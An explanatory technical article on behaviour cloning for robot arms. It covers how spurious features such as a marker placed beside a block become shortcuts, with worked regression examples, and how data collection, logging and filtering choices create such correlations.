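# Behaviour cloning from expert demonstrations in robotics: how data collection and observation design create shortcuts

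## What behaviour cloning learns and what counts as a shortcut

Behaviour cloning is a method of programming a robot by example. An expert performs the task many times while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and motor commands at each moment. A supervised learning algorithm then fits a function from the readings to the commands, and that function controls the robot. The method is practical because showing a robot how to grasp a cup is easier than writing a numerical score that rewards only grasping cups, and the robot needs no long period of trial and error. However, the recordings show which readings and commands occurred together but don't show which readings the commands depended on.

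The policy is a function that maps an observation vector to an action, such as a small movement of the gripper, at each short time step. The observation vector contains everything available to the policy at that step, such as camera images, joint angles, and perhaps a typed instruction or the last few commands. The expert produces the commands that the policy is trained to imitate, and can be a person with a hand controller, a planning program, or a controller trained earlier by another method. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the reset of the scene to the end. It is called an expert rollout when the expert controls the robot and a policy rollout when the trained policy does. A demonstration is the recording of an expert rollout.

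For example, an arm might have to reach for a block on a table. Before each episode, a human operator moves the block to a new place, then steers the arm with a hand controller while looking at the table. The observation vector holds the gripper's position, a noisy measurement of the block's position, and the position of a coloured marker. The action is the gripper movement that the operator commands. The marker has no function in the task, but the operator usually leaves it beside the block when setting up the scene, so in the recordings the arm nearly always ends up close to the marker as well.

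### What the training objective rewards

Suppose the demonstrations together contain $N$ time steps, each giving a pair of an observation vector $o_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$. Out of all the policies $\pi$ that the chosen model can represent, behaviour cloning looks for the one with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

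The loss $\ell$ measures how far the policy's output lies from the recorded action. For a gripper movement, it may be the squared distance between the two. For a choice among a few discrete commands, the most basic loss is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, as in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024). If the policy outputs probabilities, the loss can instead be the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action, as in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026).

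The average measures how closely the policy matches the expert on observations from the expert's own rollouts. It does not measure whether the gripper picked up the block, so a failed demonstration counts as much as a successful one. A one-centimetre error counts the same in free air as at the moment of grasping. The average also does not depend on how the policy computes its output, so a policy that reads the block measurement and one that reads the marker get the same score wherever their outputs match.

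Engineers usually check a policy by its held-out loss, the same average computed on demonstrations kept out of training. This can reveal that a policy has memorised its recordings, but not that it relies on the marker, because the operator left the marker beside the block in the held-out episodes too. Lazzati and colleagues use an error of this kind to study how well their policies fit the data, and explicitly do not treat it as a measure of task success.

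Even pairing $o_i$ with $a_i$ assumes that the expert was responding to $o_i$. On Libero-90, a suite of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, Lazzati and colleagues found that the observation from ten steps earlier predicted the recorded action better than the current observation. If the operators had acted on the current observation alone, an older one could not have predicted their actions better. Presumably people react late, or carry through a movement they have already decided on.

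### Distribution shift and compounding error

The expert's actions shape the observations in the training data. Once the policy controls the robot, its own actions help determine what it observes next. The operator moved the gripper towards the block along sensible paths. If the policy drifts to one side, it puts the gripper where the operator never had it. The training data contains no recorded actions for those positions, so the policy may drift further. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts is called distribution shift. Changes in the environment can also cause it, for instance when somebody tidies the table and puts the marker in a corner.

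Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the classical bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's observations, and the loss per step is at most 1, then its total loss over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by up to the order of $T^2\epsilon$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square by considering a policy that never recovers from its first error. That error falls at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and the policy then loses the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own step. Doubling the episode to 200 steps raises the expected loss to about 19 steps.

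*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* later proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can improve on this quadratic bound, even one that interacts with the environment during training. Foster and colleagues improved on it under fairly ordinary assumptions. If the expert is deterministic, the model can represent it, the same policy acts at every step, and training uses the logarithmic loss, the learned policy's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only linearly with episode length. The shortfall does not grow at all if the total reward available stays fixed as episodes get longer.

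In theory, robot arms fare worse, because guarantees like these need the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time, which is impossible when actions are real numbers. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks with stable physics and a smooth, deterministic expert in which any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations alone suffers an error that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In these worst cases, the demonstrations don't reveal which of two systems the policy is steering, and the expert's control for one destabilises the other. The paper also shows that this exponential growth can be avoided with demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, or with less simple policies, such as those that predict a chunk of several actions and carry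 it out before taking another observation. Nearly every recent large-scale robot policy works in chunks, according to Lazzati and colleagues. Their experiments confirm that chunking reduces compounding error in practice, though acting on an older observation often works as well.

All of these results take the error on the expert's data as given and describe how it grows. They are poorly suited to shortcuts, because a policy that relies on a shortcut can have a tiny error on the expert's data and a large one when the scene changes.

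### Causal features, spurious features and shortcuts

We can test whether the operator's movements depended on an input by changing only the thing that input reports and seeing whether the expert acts differently. If so, the input is a causal feature. The block's position is causal because the operator reaches further left when only the block moves left. The gripper's position is also causal, since the movement needed depends on where the gripper starts. Moving only the marker doesn't change where the operator reaches, so the marker's position is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the expert's action in the demonstrations without influencing it.

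The operator looks at the block and never sees the sensor's measurement, so a sensor error alone would not change the demonstration. The experimenter therefore has to move the block itself and let the measurement change with it. The measurement counts as a causal feature only because it tracks the block, which it does imperfectly.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) expresses the difference in the standard notation of causal inference, which separates seeing, $P(y \mid x)$, from doing, $P(y \mid do(x))$. It classes supervised learning as seeing. In the reaching task, the operator is likely to reach left when the marker is observed on the left, but putting the marker there does not change the probability that the operator reaches left.

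A spurious feature can also be an effect of the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined driving policies. One receives a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the demonstrations well, but the policy with more information does worse on the road. It has learned to brake only when the light is on, and once it takes over from the driver, nothing turns the light on until the car is already braking. The marker and the operator's reach, by contrast, both follow the block, so the marker's link to the right action can survive after the policy takes over and last until somebody moves the marker.

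Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. For a cloned policy, the term can be defined more narrowly as a learned dependence on a spurious feature. This dependence fails when the feature no longer accompanies the right action. The expert and the recordings determine whether a feature is spurious, whereas a shortcut is a property of a trained policy. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, formalise this distinction by splitting the observation into factors $u$ that matter to the task and factors $v$ that do not. A policy can learn a shortcut when the two are dependent in the training data, $p(u,v) \neq p(u)\,p(v)$, and it has learned one when its output varies with $v$.

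In imitation learning, causal confusion means that a policy relies on correlates of the expert's actions rather than their causes. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the driving failures described this way are ordinary distribution shift, made worse by feedback from the policy's actions to its inputs. In these cases the policy can observe all the relevant variables, so nothing hidden confounds the relation between observation and action. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a model able to represent the expert, behaviour cloning would recover the right rule. The brake light example fits this account fairly well, because the recordings contain some moments when a pedestrian has stepped out and the light is still off. With enough of those moments, a capable model would learn to respond to the pedestrian.

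The marker does not fit this account, because the operator sees where the block really is, the policy gets only a noisy measurement, and the marker carries some of the missing information. Spencer and colleagues grant that an unobserved common cause of this sort would keep performance poor even with infinite data. The dispute matters in practice because more demonstrations of the same kind may cure a brake-light shortcut but will only strengthen the policy's reliance on the marker.

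A policy with a shortcut fails differently from one that lacks skill. An unskilled policy stops short of the block or knocks it over, wherever the marker is. A policy with a shortcut may move smoothly and close its gripper precisely on the empty spot beside the marker. Xing and colleagues show real policies doing something similar in simulation. Three generalist models, told to put a spoon on a towel, consistently went for a coke can instead, which was a task from a different part of their training data. Anyone who counts only successes will record both kinds of failure the same way and may prescribe the same remedy.

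Reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards instead of recordings, has a related failure called goal misgeneralisation. The policy keeps its capabilities in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a proxy for the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes this failure as similar to shortcut learning, but with the emphasis on shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies.

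### Origins and present use

De Haan and colleagues trace behaviour cloning back to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964, but the usual landmark is ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a van. In 1989, Pomerleau reported training it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the curvature that would bring the vehicle back to the centre of the road. It then drove along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of a campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau planned to train the network on a human driver's steering later, and warned that it would then have to see recoveries from mistakes as well as accurate driving. He also found and blocked a possible shortcut. One input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and one output had to give the same judgement for the current image. Since the two almost always agree, the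 network could have copied the input to the output, so Pomerleau fed that input random values until the network had learned to judge from the picture. Thirty years later, de Haan and colleagues introduced the name causal confusion and deliberately added spurious features to benchmark tasks.

Engineers still train current robot policies largely by imitation. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that is built on a pretrained vision-language model and maps images and an instruction to actions. It can clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Such models typically learn by maximising the log-likelihood of recorded actions, given camera images, an instruction and proprioception, which is the robot's readings of its own body. A later model in the same series, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026),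 keeps an approximate form of that objective but is also trained on failed episodes and recordings of earlier models at work. Without further information, the model would learn to copy bad episodes as faithfully as good ones, so the researchers label episodes with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. At run time, they prompt the model for fast, high-quality work without mistakes.

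## Why supervised training uses a spurious feature: a worked example

A one-dimensional version of the reaching task is simple enough to solve by hand. The block lies at position $x$ on a line across the table, measured from the centre in units of 10 cm. Over many episodes, $x$ averages zero and has variance 1, so a typical block lies about 10 cm from the centre. Because the gripper always starts at the centre, the operator's correct movement is $a = x$.

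Instead of $x$, the policy receives a measured block position $b$, equal to $x$ plus a sensor error of variance 0.04 (typically 2 cm), and the marker's position $m$, equal to $x$ plus a placement error of variance 0.01 (typically 1 cm). The operator therefore places the marker more precisely than the sensor locates the block. The two errors are independent of each other and of $x$.

### Solving for the weights

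A linear policy computes its movement as $w_b b + w_m m$, and training chooses the two weights that minimise the average squared difference from $a$. At the minimum, the leftover error cannot correlate with either input, because a small change to that input's weight would then reduce the error further. The measured block has variance 1.04 and the marker 1.01. The covariance of the two inputs with each other, and of each with the action, is 1, because $x$ is all they share. This gives two equations:

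$$1.04\,w_b + w_m = 1, \qquad w_b + 1.01\,w_m = 1$$

Their solution is $w_b = 0.01/0.0504 \approx 0.20$ and $w_m = 0.04/0.0504 \approx 0.79$. The marker gets four times the weight of the measured block because its error has a quarter of the variance. The operator was looking at the block, but the equations don't include that information.

The average squared error on the training data is $1 - w_b - w_m \approx 0.008$, a typical miss of 0.9 cm. A policy without the marker does best with a weight of $1/1.04 \approx 0.96$ on the measured block, which gives an average squared error of 0.038, a typical miss of 2 cm.

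Now suppose that somebody else sets up the table and puts the marker down without regard to the block, but with the same spread as before (variance 1.01). The error of the policy that uses both inputs becomes

$$(1-w_b)^2 + 0.04\,w_b^2 + 1.01\,w_m^2 \approx 0.643 + 0.002 + 0.636 \approx 1.28$$

The first term is large because the policy responds to only a fifth of the block's measured displacement, and the last term is large because the policy responds to most of the marker's. If the block is 10 cm to the right and the marker 10 cm to the left, the gripper moves 6 cm to the left. The typical miss is now 11 cm, which is larger than it would be if the robot stayed still.

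| Policy | Error with the marker beside the block | Error with the marker placed independently |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both inputs | 0.008 | 1.28 |
| Uses the measured block only | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Does not move | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Held-out demonstrations share the operator's habit, so they reproduce the middle column of the table. On them, the policy that uses the marker has nearly five times less error than the one that doesn't, so an engineer who compares the two will keep it. That is the right choice if the marker stays beside the block. But if the marker lies elsewhere in more than about 2.4% of the robot's working episodes, the policy without it has the lower average error. More demonstrations of the same kind would only bring the estimated weights closer to 0.20 and 0.79.

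*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal robot policy as one that satisfies $P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$, where $u$ is the causal feature and $v$ is the shortcut feature. The best-fitting policy in this example can't meet this condition because its measurement of $u$ is noisy.

### The conditions for a shortcut

Four things had to be true for the robot to fail. First, the observation vector included the marker's position. A policy can't depend on information it doesn't receive, but a camera image may contain the marker even if nobody chose to include it.

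For the regression to use the marker, the marker also had to correlate with the action in the recordings and provide information about the action that the other inputs lacked. With a perfect sensor, the regression would give the marker no weight, even though the marker's correlation with the action is 0.995.

It also mattered that the marker was less noisy than the measured block, though a noisier marker would still get some weight. If the operator placed the marker less carefully, with a typical error of 5 cm, it would get a weight of 0.13, against 0.83 for the measured block. Moving the marker would then raise the error only to about 0.08. For neural networks, a feature that is easier to extract can have the same effect as one that is less noisy.

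These conditions make the policy depend on the marker. This dependence does no harm until the marker stops appearing with the block during deployment.

*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) analyses a similar trade-off in a small artificial environment. A linear model must predict a reward from a noisy causal feature that works in both of two places and a noise-free spurious feature that works in only one. Random exploration almost never reaches the place where the spurious feature fails, so the model learns to rely on that feature. But if the causal feature has no noise, a single visit there is enough to make it the better choice. The amount of contrary data a learner needs therefore depends partly on how noisy the causal feature is.

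### When both features predict perfectly

If both errors shrink to zero, $b$, $m$ and $x$ are equal in every recording. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 then gives zero loss, whether the weight is all on the block, all on the marker, or split between them. Once the marker's position is independent of the block's, the error is $2w_m^2$, which ranges from 0 to 2 as $w_m$ goes from 0 to 1.

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *CIVIL* for a robot that learns to pick up a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. They write the learned weights as $\hat{W} = W^* + V$, where $W^*$ are the human's true weights and $V$ is any change whose effects cancel out on the training data. Those effects still cancel out as long as the cup and bowl stay together, but not once somebody moves the bowl.

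The optimiser, which adjusts the weights during training, determines which of the equally good solutions the robot learns. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, explains that when a linear least-squares problem has many perfect solutions, gradient descent converges to the one closest to the starting weights. If both weights start at zero, the robot learns weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which give an error of 0.5 when the marker moves.

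This preference depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose the software records the marker's position in centimetres and the block's in units of 10 cm, so the marker's numbers are ten times larger. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its input, so the marker's weight grows ten times faster. That weight also multiplies numbers ten times larger, so the marker's contribution to the movement grows a hundred times faster. Training ends with the marker supplying $100/101$, or 99%, of the movement. With the units swapped, it supplies 1%. In both cases the demonstrations contain the same information and the training loss is zero, yet one robot goes to the marker and the other to the block. Rescaling all inputs to the same variance removes this effect for a list of numbers, but no equally simple correction exists for objects in a camera image.

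*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) emphasises that other optimisers reach different solutions. If an optimiser changed both weights by equal amounts, as Adam roughly does at the start of training, the marker in centimetres would supply $10/11$ of the movement, or 91%.

Gradient descent also changes every weight in proportion to the remaining error, so once the marker accounts for the action, little error is left for learning about the block. Researchers call a related effect gradient starvation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises the underlying theorem, which is that as one feature becomes stronger, the trained network responds less to the other. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) describes a similar effect in robot policies trained with squared loss. During a task,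 the camera image usually changes only subtly compared with the joint readings. The policy can reduce its loss mostly by using the joint readings, so the part of the network that processes images learns too little.

### Simplicity and availability

Neural networks trained in the standard way also tend to learn simple rules, which Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. In one experiment, they stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four kinds of image network learned to use only the digit. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on their answers, although one network could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when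 trained on the photographs alone.

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the regression example. They gave networks one simple feature that allowed 95% accuracy and several complex ones that each allowed 100%. The networks used only the simple feature and stayed at about 95% on test data. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. Least squares would have found the better solution, but these networks learned a spurious feature that was not the best predictor even in the training data.

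In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties that such experiments tend to mix. A feature's predictivity is the share of training examples in which it indicates the right answer. Its availability is how easily the model can extract it from the input. They built datasets in which they could vary each property independently, for instance by multiplying one feature by a constant. When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied on the more available feature even if it was less predictive, and deeper networks did so more strongly.

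Linear models were largely free of this bias. Unlike in the centimetres example above, the two features often disagreed in these datasets, which gives a linear model a single best solution whatever the units. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer can be biased even when the features often disagree. Hermann and colleagues proved that, in a simplified, very wide network of this kind, the bias always favours the more available of two equally predictive features.

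In images, a feature's availability can depend simply on its size. The same researchers trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. The network relied too heavily on whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that shape was less predictive. A robot policy could therefore rely more on a large, bright marker than on a small grey block, even if the operator placed the marker rather carelessly.

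In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why classifiers use spurious features even when noise and complexity don't explain it. In their simplest example, the causal feature always matches the label (+1 or −1), and the spurious one matches it with probability $p$. The first step of gradient descent changes the spurious weight in proportion to $2p-1$, so at 90% agreement it changes 0.8 times as much as the causal weight. Later steps reduce the spurious weight's share, but only with the logarithm of training time, because the gradients of the usual classification losses shrink as the fit improves. To test this on neural networks, they took a balanced dataset and duplicated the examples in which the spurious feature agreed with the label until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. The networks came to rely more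 on the spurious feature, although the copies added no new information. Nagarajan and colleagues also found a geometric cause. A classifier can use the spurious feature for the majority of examples and the causal features only for the exceptions, which takes smaller weights than fitting every example with the causal features.

Longer training therefore partly fixes the problem in their example, but it makes the problem worse in the noisy reaching task. Starting from zero, gradient descent first raises both weights to about 0.5, and only much later separates them into 0.20 and 0.79. As the weights separate, the training error falls from 0.012 to 0.008, but the error with a moved marker rises from 0.5 to 1.28.

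Later work makes these preferences look less like a fixed property of neural networks. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) shows that training with Adam produces less simplicity bias than plain gradient descent, and better generalisation on several datasets with spurious correlations. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared plain layered networks with Transformers, the architecture behind current vision-language-action models. Each feature was a parity, meaning whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and longer bit strings made it harder to extract. The Transformers handled noise better but struggled to learn complex features, even highly predictive ones with plenty of data, while the plain networks kept improving with more data. The Transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison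 doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. It is also weak evidence about pretrained models, which may already extract objects easily. Pretraining doesn't guarantee that the bias disappears, though, since Hermann and colleagues found the same kind of bias in pretrained image networks.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer an account of when more data helps. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data. With $N$ examples, the learner picks the model $p$ that minimises

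$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits needed per example because its predictions are imperfect. If the causal rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per example, it becomes the better choice after 10,000 examples. The learner uses the shortcut when it has fewer examples than that, and switches to the causal rule when given more.

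More data can also have the opposite effect, leading a learner to adopt a complicated spurious cue that it would ignore with few examples. This happens when the cue predicts better than the causal features. Marty and colleagues confirmed both transitions with images of handwritten digits, using colour as the simple cue and a set of arbitrary watermarks as the complicated one. The marker in the noisy reaching task is a cue of this harmful kind, since the policy that uses it does predict the operator better.

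### How much the causal feature adds

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, express the problem in terms of information. Let $d$ be a decision the robot has to make, $s$ a shortcut feature and $e$ the evidence that ought to settle the decision. The mutual information $I(d;e)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $e$ reduces uncertainty about $d$. What $e$ adds for a policy that already has $s$ is

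$$I(d;e \mid s) = I(d;e) - R, \qquad R = I(d;s) + I(d;e) - I(d;s,e)$$

$R$ is the redundancy, the information about the decision that both inputs provide. If the errors in the reaching task are normally distributed, the measured block alone provides 2.35 bits about the correct movement, the marker alone 3.33 bits, and both together 3.49 bits. The redundancy is therefore 2.19 bits, and the measured block adds only 0.16 bits to what the marker provides.

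A shortcut in the sense of Liu and colleagues arises when this remainder vanishes in the demonstrations, which can happen in two ways. One is collinearity, where $R \approx I(d;e)$ and the shortcut feature duplicates everything in the evidence. For example, if an object name always comes with the same verb in the instructions, a policy that has only ever picked up the bowl may grasp it when told to push it. The limiting case with a perfectly placed marker is another example of collinearity.

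The other possibility is that the decision never varies. Its uncertainty $H(d)$ is then close to zero, and since $I(d;e)$ cannot exceed $H(d)$, evidence can provide almost no information about the decision. In successful demonstrations, the robot lifts every time the gripper closes, because the operator's grasps succeed. A policy can fit these demonstrations without checking whether the gripper holds anything, so it may lift an empty gripper.

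The two cases need different data. When features are collinear, adding a distracting object that leaves the correct action unchanged can be enough, because the recorded action is still a valid label. But when the decision never varies, someone has to record the missing alternative, such as opening the gripper again after an empty grasp. More demonstrations of the same kind fix neither problem, and in Liu and colleagues' robot tests, doubling the number of demonstrations barely reduced the failures.

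The formula measures what the demonstrations contain, not necessarily what a network learns from them. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with the 95% feature, the networks did not use the complex features even though those features added plenty of information.

### Where the linear example misleads

A linear policy gives the marker the same weight whether it lies 1 cm or 50 cm from the measured block. A nonlinear policy can instead use both inputs when they roughly agree and use only the measured block when they don't.

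In the demonstrations, the two positions typically differ by about 2.2 cm. Suppose the policy ignores the marker whenever the gap exceeds about three times that amount, 6.7 cm. When the marker's position is independent of the block's, the error is then about 0.07 instead of 1.28. Some error remains because a misplaced marker sometimes lands near the block by chance. On the demonstrations, the error is 0.009, far below the 0.038 of the policy without the marker. So a policy can benefit from a spurious feature and avoid an error as large as 1.28 if it checks the feature against something else.

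But a network that could represent this rule won't necessarily learn it. With bell-shaped errors, the linear rule is the best possible predictor on the demonstrations, and the cautious rule does slightly worse (0.0088 against 0.0079). Gaps of 20 or 30 cm practically never occur in the demonstrations, so the loss doesn't determine how the policy behaves when they do occur. A network may also do worse than the linear policy, which gave the measured block a weight of 0.20, and ignore the block altogether, as Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the photographs. The cautious rule can do better than the linear rule in training only if the marker lies somewhere else in some of the demonstrations.

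## Recording expert rollouts as training pairs

The people who record the demonstrations determine whether the marker ever lies away from the block, often without thinking about it. They define the task, choose an expert, reset the scene, log the rollouts, throw some away and split the rest. Any of these steps can introduce a spurious feature.

### The success test and the expert

A success test determines when an episode ends and which recordings to keep. Suppose the reaching task now includes a grasp, and an episode succeeds if the block is 5 cm above the table within 60 steps. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, used a similar test for a desktop arm that had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The ball had to be in the basket within 30 seconds, and a ball still in the gripper at that point counted as a failure. Even with this simple test, the operator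 scored 27 of 1,340 policy rollouts incorrectly, which Cowling found by checking the scores against the recordings.

The most familiar expert is a person. Cowling's operator moved a small "leader" arm by hand while the robot copied it, and recorded 225 demonstrations of about 17 seconds each, or just over an hour of motion, not counting resets. But people have to repeat this work for every new task, and *Jacta* (2024) points out that human demonstrations are limited to what humans can do. The usual hand controllers track only the robot's gripper or hand, so people struggle to demonstrate tasks that need several fingers or the whole arm, according to Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?*

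A motion planner is a program that searches for a sequence of movements using a model of the robot and its surroundings. Building one takes engineering effort, but generating more demonstrations then takes only computing time. The model is usually simplified. Zhu and colleagues planned with smoothed contact forces, and under real physics such a plan can leave the object somewhere other than where the planner predicted. They therefore ran each plan in a full simulator and trained on what happened there.

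Training a controller by reinforcement learning requires a carefully designed reward and a long period of trial and error, but the controller can then supply actions with little further effort. Zhu and colleagues argue that it is hard to control how consistent its actions are, because a reward for predictable actions may also discourage the exploration that training needs.

Planners and trained controllers are often privileged experts, meaning they use information the policy will not have. For example, the planner in *Planning-Guided Diffusion Policy Learning for Generalizable Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) reads the exact states of the object and robot from the simulator.

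| Expert | Main cost | Consistency | Regularities it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Labour for every episode | Speed and path vary | Pauses, late reactions, scenes set up by habit |
| Motion planner | Engineering and a good simulator | Low with random search, high with greedy search | Standard grasps and paths, few recoveries |
| Trained controller | Reward design and training | Often high, but hard to adjust | One routine, so that time or posture predicts the action |
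| Privileged expert | A simulator or extra sensors | Depends on the planner or controller | Actions that depend on things the policy can't observe |

### Resetting the scene

The marker became a spurious feature during the reset, because the operator put it down beside the block. A person who resets a table 200 times will develop habits without meaning to. The order of recording can also create spurious features. If the operator records all the blocks on the left in the morning and all those on the right in the afternoon, the brightness of the image predicts which way to reach.

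Cowling recorded the demonstrations in nine batches, each under slightly different lighting, but drew the ball positions pseudorandomly for every demonstration, so any correlation between lighting and position would be due to chance. Random draws don't cover everything in a scene, so researchers must also choose what to vary and how.

### Logging on one clock

At each step, the software should store the observation and the command the expert gave in response. Timing errors are easy to make because cameras, joint sensors and hand controllers have different delays.

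Suppose the gripper is at position $g_t$, the block is at $x$, and the operator closes a fifth of the remaining distance at each step:

$$a_t = 0.2\,(x - g_t), \qquad g_{t+1} = g_t + a_t$$

The observation vector also includes the gripper's velocity, which is the distance it moved in the last step, $v_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$. Suppose the software logs every action one step late, so that it pairs $a_t$ with the observation from step $t+1$. That observation contains $v_{t+1} = g_{t+1} - g_t$, which equals $a_t$. The policy can reach zero loss by copying the velocity reading and ignoring the block and the marker. The held-out loss is zero too, because the held-out demonstrations have the same delay. On the real robot, the gripper starts at rest, so the velocity reading is zero and the policy never commands the gripper to move.

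Leaving out the velocity sensor doesn't necessarily help, since two successive camera images show the same movement. An easy test for the fault is to command a sudden movement from rest and check that the command appears in the log before the sensor readings change.

Whoever records the rollouts must also decide what to store as the action. Some planners provide only a sequence of states, as *Jacta* notes, so somebody has to derive the commands. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions training on the poses the arm reached instead of the poses the operator commanded, to keep an imprecise controller's errors out of the labels. The reached pose must come from a later step than the observation. Otherwise the joint readings already contain the label, and the policy learns to keep the arm still.

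An accurate log can cause a similar failure if the recording starts too early. In Cowling's demonstrations, the operator waited a median of 2.8 seconds before moving. Diffusion Policy, which generates a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one, failed to start moving in 106 of 110 rollouts after training on these recordings. The starting pose had always been paired with staying still, so the policy learned to stay still in that pose. When Cowling cut the idle seconds from the same demonstrations and retrained, the policy failed to start in only 15 of 150 rollouts. The two sets of rollouts took place on different days, but a model trained on the untrimmed demonstrations and tested alongside the retrained ones still failed to start in 9 of 10.

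The reason some policies never froze is less clear. Diffusion Policy predicted 1.6 seconds of actions at a time, so near the start of a demonstration its whole target was often to stay still. ACT, a Transformer trained from scratch, predicted 3.3 seconds, which usually included the departure, and it never froze. However, π0.5 predicted only about 1.7 seconds and never froze either. Trimming takes so little effort that it is worth doing even without a full explanation.

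### Discarding failures

Engineers usually delete failed demonstrations so that the policy doesn't copy them, but careless filtering also removes recoveries from mistakes. If an operator closes the gripper on nothing, opens it and tries again, a test that checks only the end of the episode would keep the demonstration. Recoveries can still be lost because operators tend to restart attempts that look clumsy, and a tight time limit leaves no room for a second try. The remaining recordings then contain only successful grasps, which can teach the policy to lift after closing the gripper even when it is empty.

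The remedy is to allow time for a second attempt and keep it in the recording. To stop the policy from copying the missed grasp, an engineer can leave the steps of that grasp out of the loss and train on the steps that follow. If the policy receives its goal as an input, even a complete failure can be useful. Zhu and colleagues relabelled their demonstrations with the object poses that the robot reached, so a plan that fell short of its target became a correct example of reaching a different pose.

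Filtering out failed attempts can also create a correlation that the random reset had avoided. Suppose the operator makes 200 attempts, placing the block and the marker each on the left or right at random, and they share a side in 100 of them. If the arm knocks the marker over in half of those 100 attempts and the operator deletes those failures, the marker is on the opposite side from the block in two thirds of the remaining episodes, which gives a correlation of −0.33 between the two sides. The operator can avoid this by repeating a failed layout until it succeeds, instead of drawing a new one, as long as every layout is feasible.

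### Experts who always take the same path

An expert's consistency can make irrelevant inputs predictive of the expert's actions. The operator in the logging example covers a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, so the gripper is 99% of the way to the block after 21 steps, wherever the block is. If the operator closes the gripper at that point and the observation vector includes a step counter, the policy can learn to close at step 21 without comparing the positions of the gripper and the block. This works until something disturbs the timing. For example, if somebody moves the block 10 cm away after step 15, the gripper will close about 2.6 cm short of it.

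Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek studied this effect in reinforcement learning in *Bad Habits* (2023) and named it policy confounding. In one of their small grid worlds, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must later go to the goal of the same colour. Once the agent always takes one path for green and another for purple, its location shows which signal it received, so it no longer has to remember the signal. When the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path onto the other, the agent could no longer choose the right goal.

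The correlation comes from the agent's own behaviour. When the agent follows its usual policy, reaching the green goal always earns +1. If an experimenter places the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward may be +1 or −1. Suau and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents came to rely in the same way on timers, their own posture or their previous actions.

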